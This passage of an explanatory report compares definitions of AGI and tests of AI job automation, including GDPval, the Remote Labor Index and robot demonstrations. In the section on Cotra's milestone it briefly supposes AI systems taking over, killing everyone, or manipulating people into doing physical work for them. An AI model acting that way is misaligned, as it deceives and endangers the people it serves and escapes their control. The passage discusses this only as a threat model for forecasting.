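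The panel's dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. But 18 months is a short record for judging a forecast for 2050, and fast progress on software is weak evidence of how soon AI will outdo the best marriage counsellors.

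### Breadth and performance as separate scales

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024, all at Google DeepMind) proposes a grid that rates AI systems by breadth and performance, whereas a single date treats AGI as either present or absent. A system is narrow if it does a clearly defined set of tasks, and general if it does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Most performance levels are defined by comparison with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with fluent writers.

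| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Watson, the quiz-show system | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer | None |
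| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A system's general level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may reach a different level on some of them. The researchers judged the chatbots of September 2023 competent at short essays and simple programming, but only emerging at most other tasks. Those ratings are now out of date, but the levels are still usable.

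Physical ability adds to a system's breadth, but Morris and colleagues don't require it for AGI, partly because robotics lagged behind other kinds of AI. A system could therefore qualify as an Expert AGI without being able to do physical tasks such as washing dishes. The grid also omits cost and adoption, so a system that can do the tasks in a demonstration qualifies even if nobody can afford to run it.

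The grid is less strict than HLMI in one respect. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so one peculiar task that they can't do would postpone it indefinitely. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, though they decline to give a number. They also don't choose the tasks, because they want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new ones. That would make it harder for developers to train for the test, but it would also let testers who disliked a result keep adding tasks until the machine failed.

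They leave open whether the people in the comparison may use AI themselves. For example, they would rather compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none. By the same reasoning, if accountants use AI, a machine has to beat half of those AI-assisted accountants to reach the 50th percentile, and that standard will rise whenever the tools improve.

### Machines that could carry on alone

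In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed a completely self-sufficient AI population as a milestone. This means AI systems and physical equipment that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The milestone doesn't involve comparing machines with workers.

This would take a lot of physical work. To keep running, the AIs would have to use robots to maintain power stations and the buildings that house their chips. They could make some extra copies by running more efficient software on the same chips, but would eventually need more hardware. Robots might then have to mine very pure quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. The AIs would also have to repair and replace the robots, find substitutes for materials that ran out, and protect themselves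 against events such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to require science and technology well beyond what people have now.

She prefers this milestone partly because people can stretch the term AGI to cover existing systems, and readers interpret phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" very differently. Her main professional interest is whether AI could take over the world. Self-sufficiency matters directly to that danger because AIs that killed everyone before they could maintain their own power supply would also destroy themselves. She adds that AI could be dangerous earlier, for instance by manipulating people into doing the physical work.

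Unlike HLMI and FAOL, the milestone depends on deployment. If people still did all the maintenance at power stations, the AIs might not have enough robots in place to survive, even if they knew how to do the work. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects the companies that make AI and chips to automate their own work within a couple of years of having the means, so anyone who expects a much longer delay has a real disagreement with her about the future.

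Cotra thinks a population of machines that could survive without humans might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. By her estimate, if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the machines could probably continue for centuries. Her date is 62 years before the FAOL date, even though machines able to maintain power grids and build chip factories would have mastered many of the hardest manual occupations. Her estimate is one person's view, whereas the FAOL date averages the answers of many researchers.

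Unusually for a test of job replacement, Cotra's milestone leaves out the work of looking after people, such as nursing, teaching and cutting hair. A population of machines could be self-sufficient without being able to do any of this work, because the test assumes no humans are alive to need it. Nobody can run the test, either. Cotra expects a period in which people still do a few jobs in the supply chain and it is unclear whether the machines could manage without them.

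The comparison of definitions below uses the Competent level to represent the grid because Morris and colleagues consider it the closest match to most earlier ideas of AGI.

| Definition | Physical work | Cost | Human comparator | Latest median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | In | In | Human workers, level unspecified | 2042 |
| Full automation of labour | In | In | Human workers, level unspecified | 2098 |
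| AGI on the 2026 forecasting panel | Mainly physical occupations out | Out | Professional at the 90th percentile | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
| Competent AGI | Out | Out | Skilled adult at the 50th percentile | None given |
| Self-sufficient AI population | In | Out | None | No survey; Cotra says more likely than not by early 2036 |

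## Tests built from office tasks and freelance projects

Since 2025, several groups have tested AI on work that professionals have already done. They give the AI the same instructions and files the professionals had, and someone marks the result. These tests measure performance on actual tasks, whereas surveys of experts produce only opinions. Marking a result is also much faster than running a trial in a real job, which takes months, so testers can cover dozens of occupations.

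The two best-known tests of this kind give very different results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did at least as well as a professional in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, a test of office tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, judges accepted only 6.3% of GPT-5.5's work. Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of work in each test and the standard the judges apply.

### How OpenAI chose the tasks in GDPval

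In *GDPval*, OpenAI selected 44 occupations from across the US economy. It began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product in the second quarter of 2024, including government, health care, manufacturing and finance. In each sector, it looked for the five mostly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. OpenAI used the language model GPT-4o to classify each occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or non-digital. People in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

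The occupations in GDPval include social workers, concierges and police supervisors, who also do much of their work in person. GDPval tests only their computer work, so even a perfect score for social workers would not cover home visits.

Professionals from each occupation wrote the tasks. They needed at least four years of experience, had 14 on average, and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each wrote a request like one a manager or client might send, attached any files it referred to, and supplied a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI to compare three tests, gives the example of an account manager at a medical equipment maker who has to prepare a quote from a price list and make sure it meets certain World Health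 Organization standards.

The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and the longest take weeks. Experts reviewed each one at least three times, and the writers revised it between reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation.

OpenAI left out manual work and any task that depends heavily on unwritten know-how, confidential personal data, a company's own software or conversation with other people. Each request also contains the full context, whereas at work, finding out what the client wants can be a large part of the job. In a separate experiment, models did worse when OpenAI gave them less context.

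### The win-or-tie rate

OpenAI's first published scores cover 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. Each model attempted every task three times, and three professionals from the relevant occupation judged each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The judges saw the request and the files, and ranked the competing pieces of work, which were unlabeled. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so testing one model took roughly a working year of expert time.

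The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which judges rate the machine's work at least as good as the professional's:

win-or-tie rate = (wins + ties) / all comparisons.

According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score in February 2026. It won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, for a win-or-tie rate of 74%. The standard GPT-5.2 won 50% and tied 21%, for a rate of 71%. The two models look almost equal by this measure, although the Pro version won ten percentage points more often. Epoch AI publishes both the win-or-tie rate and the win rate, and shows the win rate by default.

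A model as good as the professionals would score above 50%, because ties count in its favour. If judges call 14% of comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, each side wins 43% and has a win-or-tie rate of 57%. The rate also counts comparisons rather than tasks, so a model that scores 74% might do about three-quarters of the tasks reliably and fail the rest, or it might do every task well on about three attempts out of four. An employer could hand over the reliable tasks in the first case, but would have to check the model's work constantly in the second.

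The comparisons were probably not completely blind. OpenAI removed the models' names from the files but didn't change the style. Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models used many dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A judge who recognised a model might have graded its work more harshly or more leniently, and the published results don't show which.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original round, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a test that its own models win, so it is somewhat reassuring that a competitor's model did best. Claude was strongest on appearance, such as page layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to turn its files into images and check how they looked, the share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting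 errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The instructions added no knowledge of law or nursing, so part of the score measures presentation, which is not necessarily a flaw because clients care about it too.

OpenAI also estimated the savings for a hypothetical expert who tries the model, checks the result and, if necessary, tries again and finally does the task by hand. Its models could save time and money even with the checking included. Because the expert is still needed, the estimate is better evidence that AI can make professionals cheaper to employ than that it can replace them.

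Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, ahead of GPT-5.4 (83.0%), Claude Opus 4.7 (80.3%) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (67.3%). GPT-5.5's result appears to be the highest official score so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of a newer model, leaves out GDPval and reports results on other tests of professional work, including AutomationBench, on which Astra scored 41.4%. GDPval may be approaching saturation, when the best systems score so high that a test no longer separates them. Brand and Burnham already considered it the closest to saturation of the three tests they compared.

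Two features of the test could have made it easier over time. OpenAI published the 220 tasks, so developers can tune their models to them. And about 5% of the tasks, by Brand and Burnham's count, concern events that were in the future when the experts wrote them, such as changes in the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a model with web access can now look up what happened. Hindsight on 5% of tasks can't explain much of a rise of 37 percentage points, but nobody outside the companies can easily tell how much tuning has contributed.

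### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built their test, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), mostly from work that freelancers had already done for clients. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and dropped those that involve physical work or a long wait for results, such as improving a website's position in search engines. They also excluded projects that require contact with the client. They then advertised for freelancers in the remaining 43 categories and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each.

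The researchers recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform. After checking 550 projects and adding some from elsewhere, they chose 240, which cover 23 Upwork categories. They keep 230 of these private so that developers can't train models on them.

Each project contains a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One was a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of its features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another was an arrangement of "Singin' in the Rain" for particular instruments, which took 30 hours. The average project took 28.9 hours, but the median was 11.5, because a minority of very long projects raises the average. The median price was $200. The freelancers reported the hours themselves, though Brand and Burnham note that the reported hours correlate well with what clients paid, which makes the figures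 more believable.

Judges must be able to inspect the results in a web browser, so the researchers left out work such as the programming behind a website. The sample therefore leans towards design, video, audio and architecture, and omits some of the programming that language models are good at.

The judges compare the machine's work with the professional's and choose one of three ratings. The lowest means that a reasonable client would reject the machine's work. The middle rating means that the client would accept it and that it meets the brief as well as the professional's work does. The highest means that it is also better overall than the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive the middle or highest rating. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes for each project, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. Unlike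 the judges in GDPval, these judges know which work is the professional's.

Three people judge each project in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the majority decides. RLI reports that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because nearly all the early projects failed, and two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. GDPval's experts agreed only 71% of the time, but they were comparing work of similar quality, so less of their agreement could come from always giving the same answer.

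The researchers also measure results in money. "Dollars earned" is the total the freelancers charged for the projects that the machine completes. "Autoflation" is the percentage by which the total cost of all the projects falls if a client uses the machine wherever it succeeds at a lower price. Suppose one project costs $200 and another costs $1,000, and a machine can complete only the first, for $50. Its automation rate is 50%. It earns $200 of the possible $1,200, or 17%. The client's total bill falls from $1,200 to $1,050, so autoflation is 12.5%.

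### From 2.5% to about 16%

At the launch in October 2025, the best system, an AI agent called Manus, completed six of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had completed ten (4.17%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from July 2026, gives automation rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

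Some reports give Fable 5 a slightly higher score, such as the 16.1% in the newsletter Import AI (2026). According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covers only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%. The 15.8% figure, which Scale Labs also lists, corresponds to 38 projects out of 240, so it almost certainly covers the full set. No score for a later model, such as GPT-6 Astra, seems to have been published.

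Small differences between the scores mean little. The early models were often one project apart, and newer ones didn't always do better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed only three projects, fewer than several older systems. Even if the 240 projects were a random sample of freelance work, Fable 5's score would have a margin of error of four to five percentage points, but its lead over the 2025 models is far too large to be chance.

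But the testers also changed how they ran the models. A model needs a scaffold, the software that provides tools, files and repeated attempts. Brand and Burnham report that in the first round, models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Scale Labs also limited spending to $30 per project. The testers then extended the time and installed more programs.

By July 2026, each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics chip when needed. Another AI agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back for revision until the work met its standards or the money ran out. The spending limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose developer charges more for the same amount of text.

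The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore combines better models, better scaffolds and larger budgets. The testers could separate these effects by running an older model such as Opus 4.6 in the new setup, but they don't seem to have published such a result. The scores within the July round are easier to compare. Fable 5 completed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 completed 20 with the same kind of scaffold. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but the Center for AI Safety set the limits so that most projects would finish without reaching them, so the extra money probably explains little of the gap. Newer models are clearly better at this work. However, anyone who extends the trend into 2027 is assuming that scaffolds will keep improving and budgets will keep growing as fast as they did in those nine months, and any gain from adding a critic can't be repeated.

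Larger budgets also make it harder for AI to cost less than a person. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 on every project and completed 15.8% of them, computing would cost about $950 per accepted project, while half of the freelancers charged $200 or less. Actual spending was probably well below the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to pick out the good results, and in July about five out of six were unacceptable.

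### Automated judges are too generous

Because human judging is slow and expensive, the Center for AI Safety also built an AI agent to do it. The agent opened both the human's and the AI's work and judged whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers set its strictness so that its pass rate for four earlier models roughly matched the human judges' rate of 3.3%. They then tested it on two models that they hadn't used to set the strictness.

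| Model | Human judges | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used to set the strictness | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge didn't have to be wrong very often to produce these errors. It passed 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 15. Disagreeing with people on as few as 28 of the 240 projects, or 12%, would have been enough to nearly triple the score. When most of the work is unacceptable, wrongly passing even a small share of it can more than double the number of passes.

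One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can be fooled. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it. AI agents are still weak at using such programs, so an automated judge is likely to miss some of the faults that the AI doing the project failed to avoid.

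The automated judge was better at comparing models, ranking them in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval also compares, choosing the better of two pieces of work. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than they agreed with each other. That figure comes from 2025 models, though, and the Center's judge was accurate on older models too. OpenAI still recommends human experts.

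Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses GDPval's public tasks in a separate test called GDPval-AA. As Brand and Burnham explain, Gemini 3 Pro compares the work of two models at a time, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, as in chess. A model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. The test doesn't include human work, so the ratings show which model is better but not whether any model is as good as a professional. They could stay the same even if every model improved. Mazeika and colleagues also publish Elo ratings, but include the professionals and fix their rating at 1,000, so a model that overtook them would score above 1,000.

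### Longer projects aren't harder for machines

METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete, which assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines. The Center for AI Safety checked this on the Remote Labor Index and found that models were, if anything, slightly more successful on projects that take people longer. The models still can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which can be quick work for a skilled person. Yet they need only a few minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours.

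Each model in the July round completed only 15 to 38 projects, so a slight downward trend would be hard to detect, though a steep one would probably have been visible. The Center accepts that the assumption works in narrower fields such as programming, where the tasks are more alike.

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham attributed the low scores partly to the long hours and partly to the models' weakness with images and sound. If longer projects aren't harder for machines, that weakness is probably the more important cause, and testers can't make a test harder for AI just by choosing work that takes people longer.

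### Messy files and unfamiliar workplaces

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the machine only the files it needs, but APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, adds irrelevant ones. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and take an expert about two hours on average. In one, the machine has to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The folder also contains files about an unrelated client and privacy laws from outside Europe. The irrelevant files make the test more like working on an office computer, though Brand and Burnham say they can't tell how realistic the mix is.

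About 90% of the tasks require a written answer. A language model marks each answer against a list of facts it should contain, so work that only looks good is less likely to pass than it would be if the grader were judging a whole design. The top score in February 2026 was 30%, by Opus 4.6. This probably understates how well the model would do on ordinary work of this kind, because Mercor's experts used language models to make the tasks harder. The scaffold also gave each model 79 separate tools to manage, many of which only wrapped programs the model could have used directly.

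JobBench (May 2026) concentrates on tasks that workers want to hand over. This helps show where AI would be welcome, but those tasks may not be typical of the workers' jobs. DAYJOB (October 2026) adds long professional assignments, which may show whether a machine can keep many parts of a piece of work consistent. A two-hour task can hardly test this.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work. In February, one of its researchers gave AI several of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger trial from October, with tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch held their work to the standard it expects of staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%.

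Hong and colleagues marked the results against lists of requirements, so models can get points for incomplete work, and a score of 65% doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work. A model that met 65% of the requirements on every task would score 65% without finishing a single task. The same work would score 0% on the Remote Labor Index if the missing parts were important enough for a client to reject it.

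### Why one model can score 85% and 6%

| Test | Sample | Average human hours | Judge | Top score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 office tasks from 44 occupations, 220 of them used for the first scores | 7 | Professionals, who compare unlabelled work | 84.9% wins or ties (GPT-5.5, by July 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects, mostly from freelancers | 29 | Three trained people, who compare the work with a professional's | 15.8% of projects (Fable 5, July 2026) |
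| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law | 2 | A language model with a list of required facts | 30% (Opus 4.6, February 2026) |

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The main reason is probably that GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, while Remote Labor Index projects mostly involve producing visual or audio work. Results within the Remote Labor Index support this explanation. According to Scale Labs, the early successes included report writing and data retrieval, which are close to office work, along with logos, advertisements and some audio tasks. In 45.6% of the failures, the AI's work looked amateurish or even childlike.

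The judges also apply different standards. In GDPval, they only decide which of two pieces of work is better, so a machine's report with a wrong total can still beat a professional's report that leaves out a whole section. In the Remote Labor Index, the machine fails if a reasonable client would refuse to accept its work. A machine whose work is usually a little better than a professional's but sometimes unusable can do well on GDPval, because an unusable report counts the same as one that loses narrowly.

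Many freelance projects also consist of several parts that all have to be right. If a machine gets each part right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it would complete 80% of one-part tasks but only 26% (0.8 to the power of 6) of projects like the earbuds, which need a 3D model and five animations. With twelve parts, it would complete 7%. Missing or unfinished parts contributed to 35.7% of the early failures. But longer projects presumably tend to have more parts, so under this explanation success should have fallen as the hours rose, and it didn't.

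The judges of the Remote Labor Index could measure how much of the gap comes from their stricter standard by deciding whether a client would accept GPT-5.5's work for GDPval. If they accepted 60% of it, the standard would explain about 25 of the 79 percentage points between the two scores, and most of the rest would come from the difference in the kind of work. Both tests also give the model a complete brief and no colleagues to deal with, so Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that professionals delegate and check more work, rather than that their jobs disappear.

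## Physical work in warehouses, factories and construction

Testers can give the same spreadsheet task to twenty AI models in an afternoon, but a robot that unloads boxes has to be where the boxes are, and someone has to put them back after each attempt. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that testers need either large simulations or real hardware, both expensive, and that resetting the scene adds work that tests of language models don't require. RoboArena, a project that ranks robot control programs, relies on volunteers to compare them in pairs, and some teams often left their comparisons unfinished. Most of the evidence about physical work therefore comes from companies' own demonstrations and from machines already in commercial use.

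### Four measures and five stages

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI. They assessed each task on reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and transfer, which means success with objects, places or tasks absent from the system's training.

A single figure like GDPval's win-or-tie rate would leave out too much for physical work, because some mistakes, such as dropping a jar, can't be fixed the way a bad spreadsheet can. Speed also matters more than in office work, because robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. They can make up some of the difference by working longer. A robot that takes two and a half times as long as a person can do an eight-hour shift's work in 20 hours, while one that takes four times as long does only five hours' worth in that time. Longer hours can help clear a warehouse backlog, but they don't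 help when customers want their meals at noon.

Rivière and Denain consider skill transfer the main obstacle. A person who can pack one kind of box can usually pack another, but most demonstrations show a robot trained for a specific task and setting. They advise assuming that a skill doesn't transfer unless the demonstration shows it does.

They then placed each task at one of five stages.

| Stage | Condition | Example |
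|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Building flat-pack furniture |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a computer |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability | Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt |
| Pilot deployment | Real use, limited in area or scope | Delivering food |
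| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value and adequate safety and quality | Picking varied items in a warehouse |

The scale combines capability and adoption, so a robot could move from "validated in lab" to "pilot deployment" because a warehouse bought it, without getting any better at the work.

Epoch AI's scale covers only robots that perceive their surroundings and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots in use today. Leaving out remotely operated robots makes sense in a test of job replacement, because a person is still doing the work. Leaving out scripted robots is harder to justify, because an arm that welds the same joint on thousands of cars does work that a welder would otherwise do, even if it can't perceive the car. According to R&D World's *NVIDIA-backed robotics startup RLWRLD targets dexterous labor worth trillions with RLDX-1*,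 the robot maker FANUC has had a factory since 2001 in which robots build other robots, unsupervised for up to 30 days at a time. Epoch AI's scale is a good measure of autonomy, but it understates how much factory work machines already do. SemiAnalysis' *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* grades robots by ability instead of grading tasks, and it includes the repetitive machines of car factories. It places them below Level 1, which requires a robot to find and pick up items in varying positions.

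### Warehouse picking

To pass the picking test, a robot has to move objects of widely varying weight and fragility with over 99% reliability, adjusting its grip to avoid damaging them. Rivière and Denain rated this task "production deployment" based on evidence from two machines.

Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed robotic arm that takes goods from storage pods and puts them into compartments. It handles books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and a person steps in when it can't manage an item. Stretch, made by Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers onto a conveyor belt, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring the robot to the right place first. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots like these are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%.

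The written criterion covers both fragile and heavy items, but the evidence for fragile items comes from Vulcan and the evidence for heavy boxes comes from Stretch, so neither robot has clearly passed the whole test. This may not matter to an employer, since a warehouse can use both robots, just as a company could pass Nilsson's employment test with many special-purpose machines. The reliability figure is weaker evidence because it comes from interviews rather than a published count of failures.

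R&D World reported that by May 2026 Amazon's Vulcan robot could handle roughly three-quarters of the types of item in the company's fulfilment centres. Its share of the actual picking could be lower if the remaining types include popular products.

Amazon makes Vulcan's task easier by choosing the pods and lighting, fixing the arm in one place and keeping people out of its working area. The robot doesn't need to cope with anything the company has standardised, so it can be useful with very little ability to transfer its skills to new conditions. Some companies go further and rebuild the site around the machines. Staples Canada, for example, replaced the conveyors in its largest fulfilment centre with robots.

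A robot on a redesigned site may do an easier task than the worker did, but it can still replace the worker, because the company only needs the goods to leave the building.

### Figure's parcel robots

Rivière and Denain's parcel test requires a robot to handle cartons, padded envelopes and plastic bags on a conveyor belt well enough to replace the person at that position. In the closest demonstration, the company Figure showed a humanoid robot sorting parcels for an hour in an unedited video. The robot was about 95% accurate and roughly four times slower than an average worker. Rivière and Denain rated the task "validated in lab" because they knew of no commercial use, and noted that Figure hadn't shown the robot working with other types of parcel.

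The comparison with a worker depends heavily on the assumed human speed. The newsletter Superintelligence quotes Figure as saying that its robot's time per parcel fell from 6.3 to 4.3 seconds as training data increased from 10 to 60 hours of demonstrations. Barcode accuracy rose from 88% to about 95%. Figure also credits a visual memory and force sensing for the improvement in *Scaling Helix*. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, puts the human average at about three seconds, according to Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026). At 4.3 seconds, the robot would take 43% longer than that. It would take four times as long as a person only if people sorted a parcel in about 1.1 seconds.

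In May 2026, Figure livestreamed a new run with a newer robot and control system. The robots had to find each parcel's barcode, pick the parcel up and put it barcode-down on the belt. Figure planned to stop after eight hours but kept going.

| Reported by | Running time | Parcels | Average seconds per parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* | Over 17 hours | Over 22,000 | 2.8 |
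| Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* | Over 24 hours | Over 28,000 | 3.1 |
| techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* | 64 hours | Over 80,000 | 2.9 |

The averages are approximate because they come from dividing the running times by the parcel counts. They include the time lost to drops and resets, and they match Adcock's figure for people. But if people really take 1.1 seconds per parcel, the robots were two to three times slower.

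Figure's parcel-sorting run was much better evidence of endurance than of accuracy. techAU reports that the belt in Figure's building looped back to the start, so the robots kept sorting the same parcels. They sometimes misjudged a grip or dropped a bag, and the parcel counts don't show how many labels ended up facing down. At 95% accuracy, 80,000 parcels would include 4,000 mistakes, and at 99.9% they would include 80. TechRepublic also cautions that the results come from Figure's own broadcast rather than an independent test. A warehouse could learn more by testing the robots on its own parcels for a week and counting the failed scans.

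The run also allows a rough cost estimate. Four robots took turns, apparently with one working at a time, and Fox News reports that another robot could take over when one needed maintenance. Staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so four robots would replace about four people. Rivière and Denain give a price of $130,000 per robot, so four would cost $520,000 before maintenance, electricity and the wages of anyone who monitors them. That is about three years' pay for the position at $20 an hour.

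### Delivery robots

The food-delivery test requires a robot to carry a meal at least 500 metres through public streets or airspace in no more than twice the time a person would take. By February 2026, Uber Eats had been using wheeled robots in parts of Japan for nearly two years, and Just Eat was using four-legged ones in the UK. Wing and Zipline were delivering food by drone in a few American cities and towns. All these services operated only in small areas, and the wheeled robots occasionally got stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road. Rivière and Denain therefore rated food delivery as a pilot.

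Public streets are much less predictable than warehouses, but moving around allows larger errors than handling things. A robot can still cross a room if it is 10 cm off course, but it will miss a glass if its reach is off by that much. This helps explain why some robots work well in places that nobody has rebuilt for them. Caterpillar and Komatsu have supplied thousands of driverless trucks, mainly to remote mines. The Hydrus robot inspects pipes and the seabed at depths of up to 300 metres, work that would otherwise require divers or remotely operated vehicles.

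Some robots still have people monitoring them, and how many jobs this leaves depends on how many robots each person can monitor. A company that needs one monitor per robot hasn't saved any labour, but if one person can monitor fifty robots, those robots could replace most of fifty couriers.

### Cables and flat-pack furniture

Assembly is harder because robots have to be precise and cope with variation. In Rivière and Denain's cable test, the robot gets a standard desktop computer case with the components already mounted. It has to connect at least three types of cable, including a power cable and one for an external device. The computer must then start and work normally.

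No robot had attempted the whole task by February 2026. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 had plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer and removed them. In another experiment, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector every time, but took 27 seconds for each. The battery maker CATL claimed that its humanoid robots could insert connectors on flexible cables into battery packs at human speed, with 99% reliability, which is impressive if true because flexible cables twist and sag. But in all three cases the sockets were easy to reach, and none of the robots had to route a cable through a cramped case where it could hardly see the socket.

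The pass condition, whether the computer works, is unusually clear, but the task description sets no time limit or required success rate, so a robot that succeeded once in twenty attempts could arguably pass.

The furniture test is stricter. The robot has to build something comparable to IKEA's NORDKISA dressing table, taking at most four times as long as an average person. Its training can't have included the table used in the test, so it has to apply skills it learned from other tasks. The finished table has to be sound enough for normal use.

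In the closest demonstration, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, picked up planks for a simple shelf and held them in place while a person drove all the screws. The robot handled only one type of plank, and the last one had special handles for easier gripping. It didn't use tools, handle screws or brackets, or build a second piece of furniture. Holding planks is useful, but a person who had to stand next to the robot and drive every screw would save little time.

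Progress on precise tasks has surprised at least one expert, though. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges said he had expected tasks such as inserting a key to require a sense of force. A robot from the company Physical Intelligence did them with cameras alone, after people had demonstrated each task hundreds of times by remote control. It succeeded on about 52% of attempts across the challenges. Rivière and Denain saw no sign that it could open an unfamiliar lock, and noticed that it oriented the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks.

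### DexBench

In June 2026, the South Korean robotics company RLWRLD (2026) announced DexBench, a more general test of manual work than those involving furniture and computer cables. RLWRLD is developing it with the chip maker NVIDIA.

Ryu, Ahn and Cho explain in *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation* that DexBench places each task on two axes. One is how hard the object is to perceive and control, ranging from rigid metal parts at the easy end to soft or unpredictable materials at the hard end. A task also becomes harder when the robot has to judge force, when things move quickly, or when its hand blocks the camera's view of the important detail.

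The other axis is hand skill. BriefGlance's *The New Gold Standard* (2026) lists the five kinds:

- grasp diversity, or finding a secure grip on objects of different shapes
- spatial precision, or making contact in exactly the right place
- temporal precision, or acting at the right moment when something moves or briefly disappears from view
- contact precision, or using force to detect a slip or push an unseen part into place
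- context awareness, or splitting a job into steps and recovering when one fails

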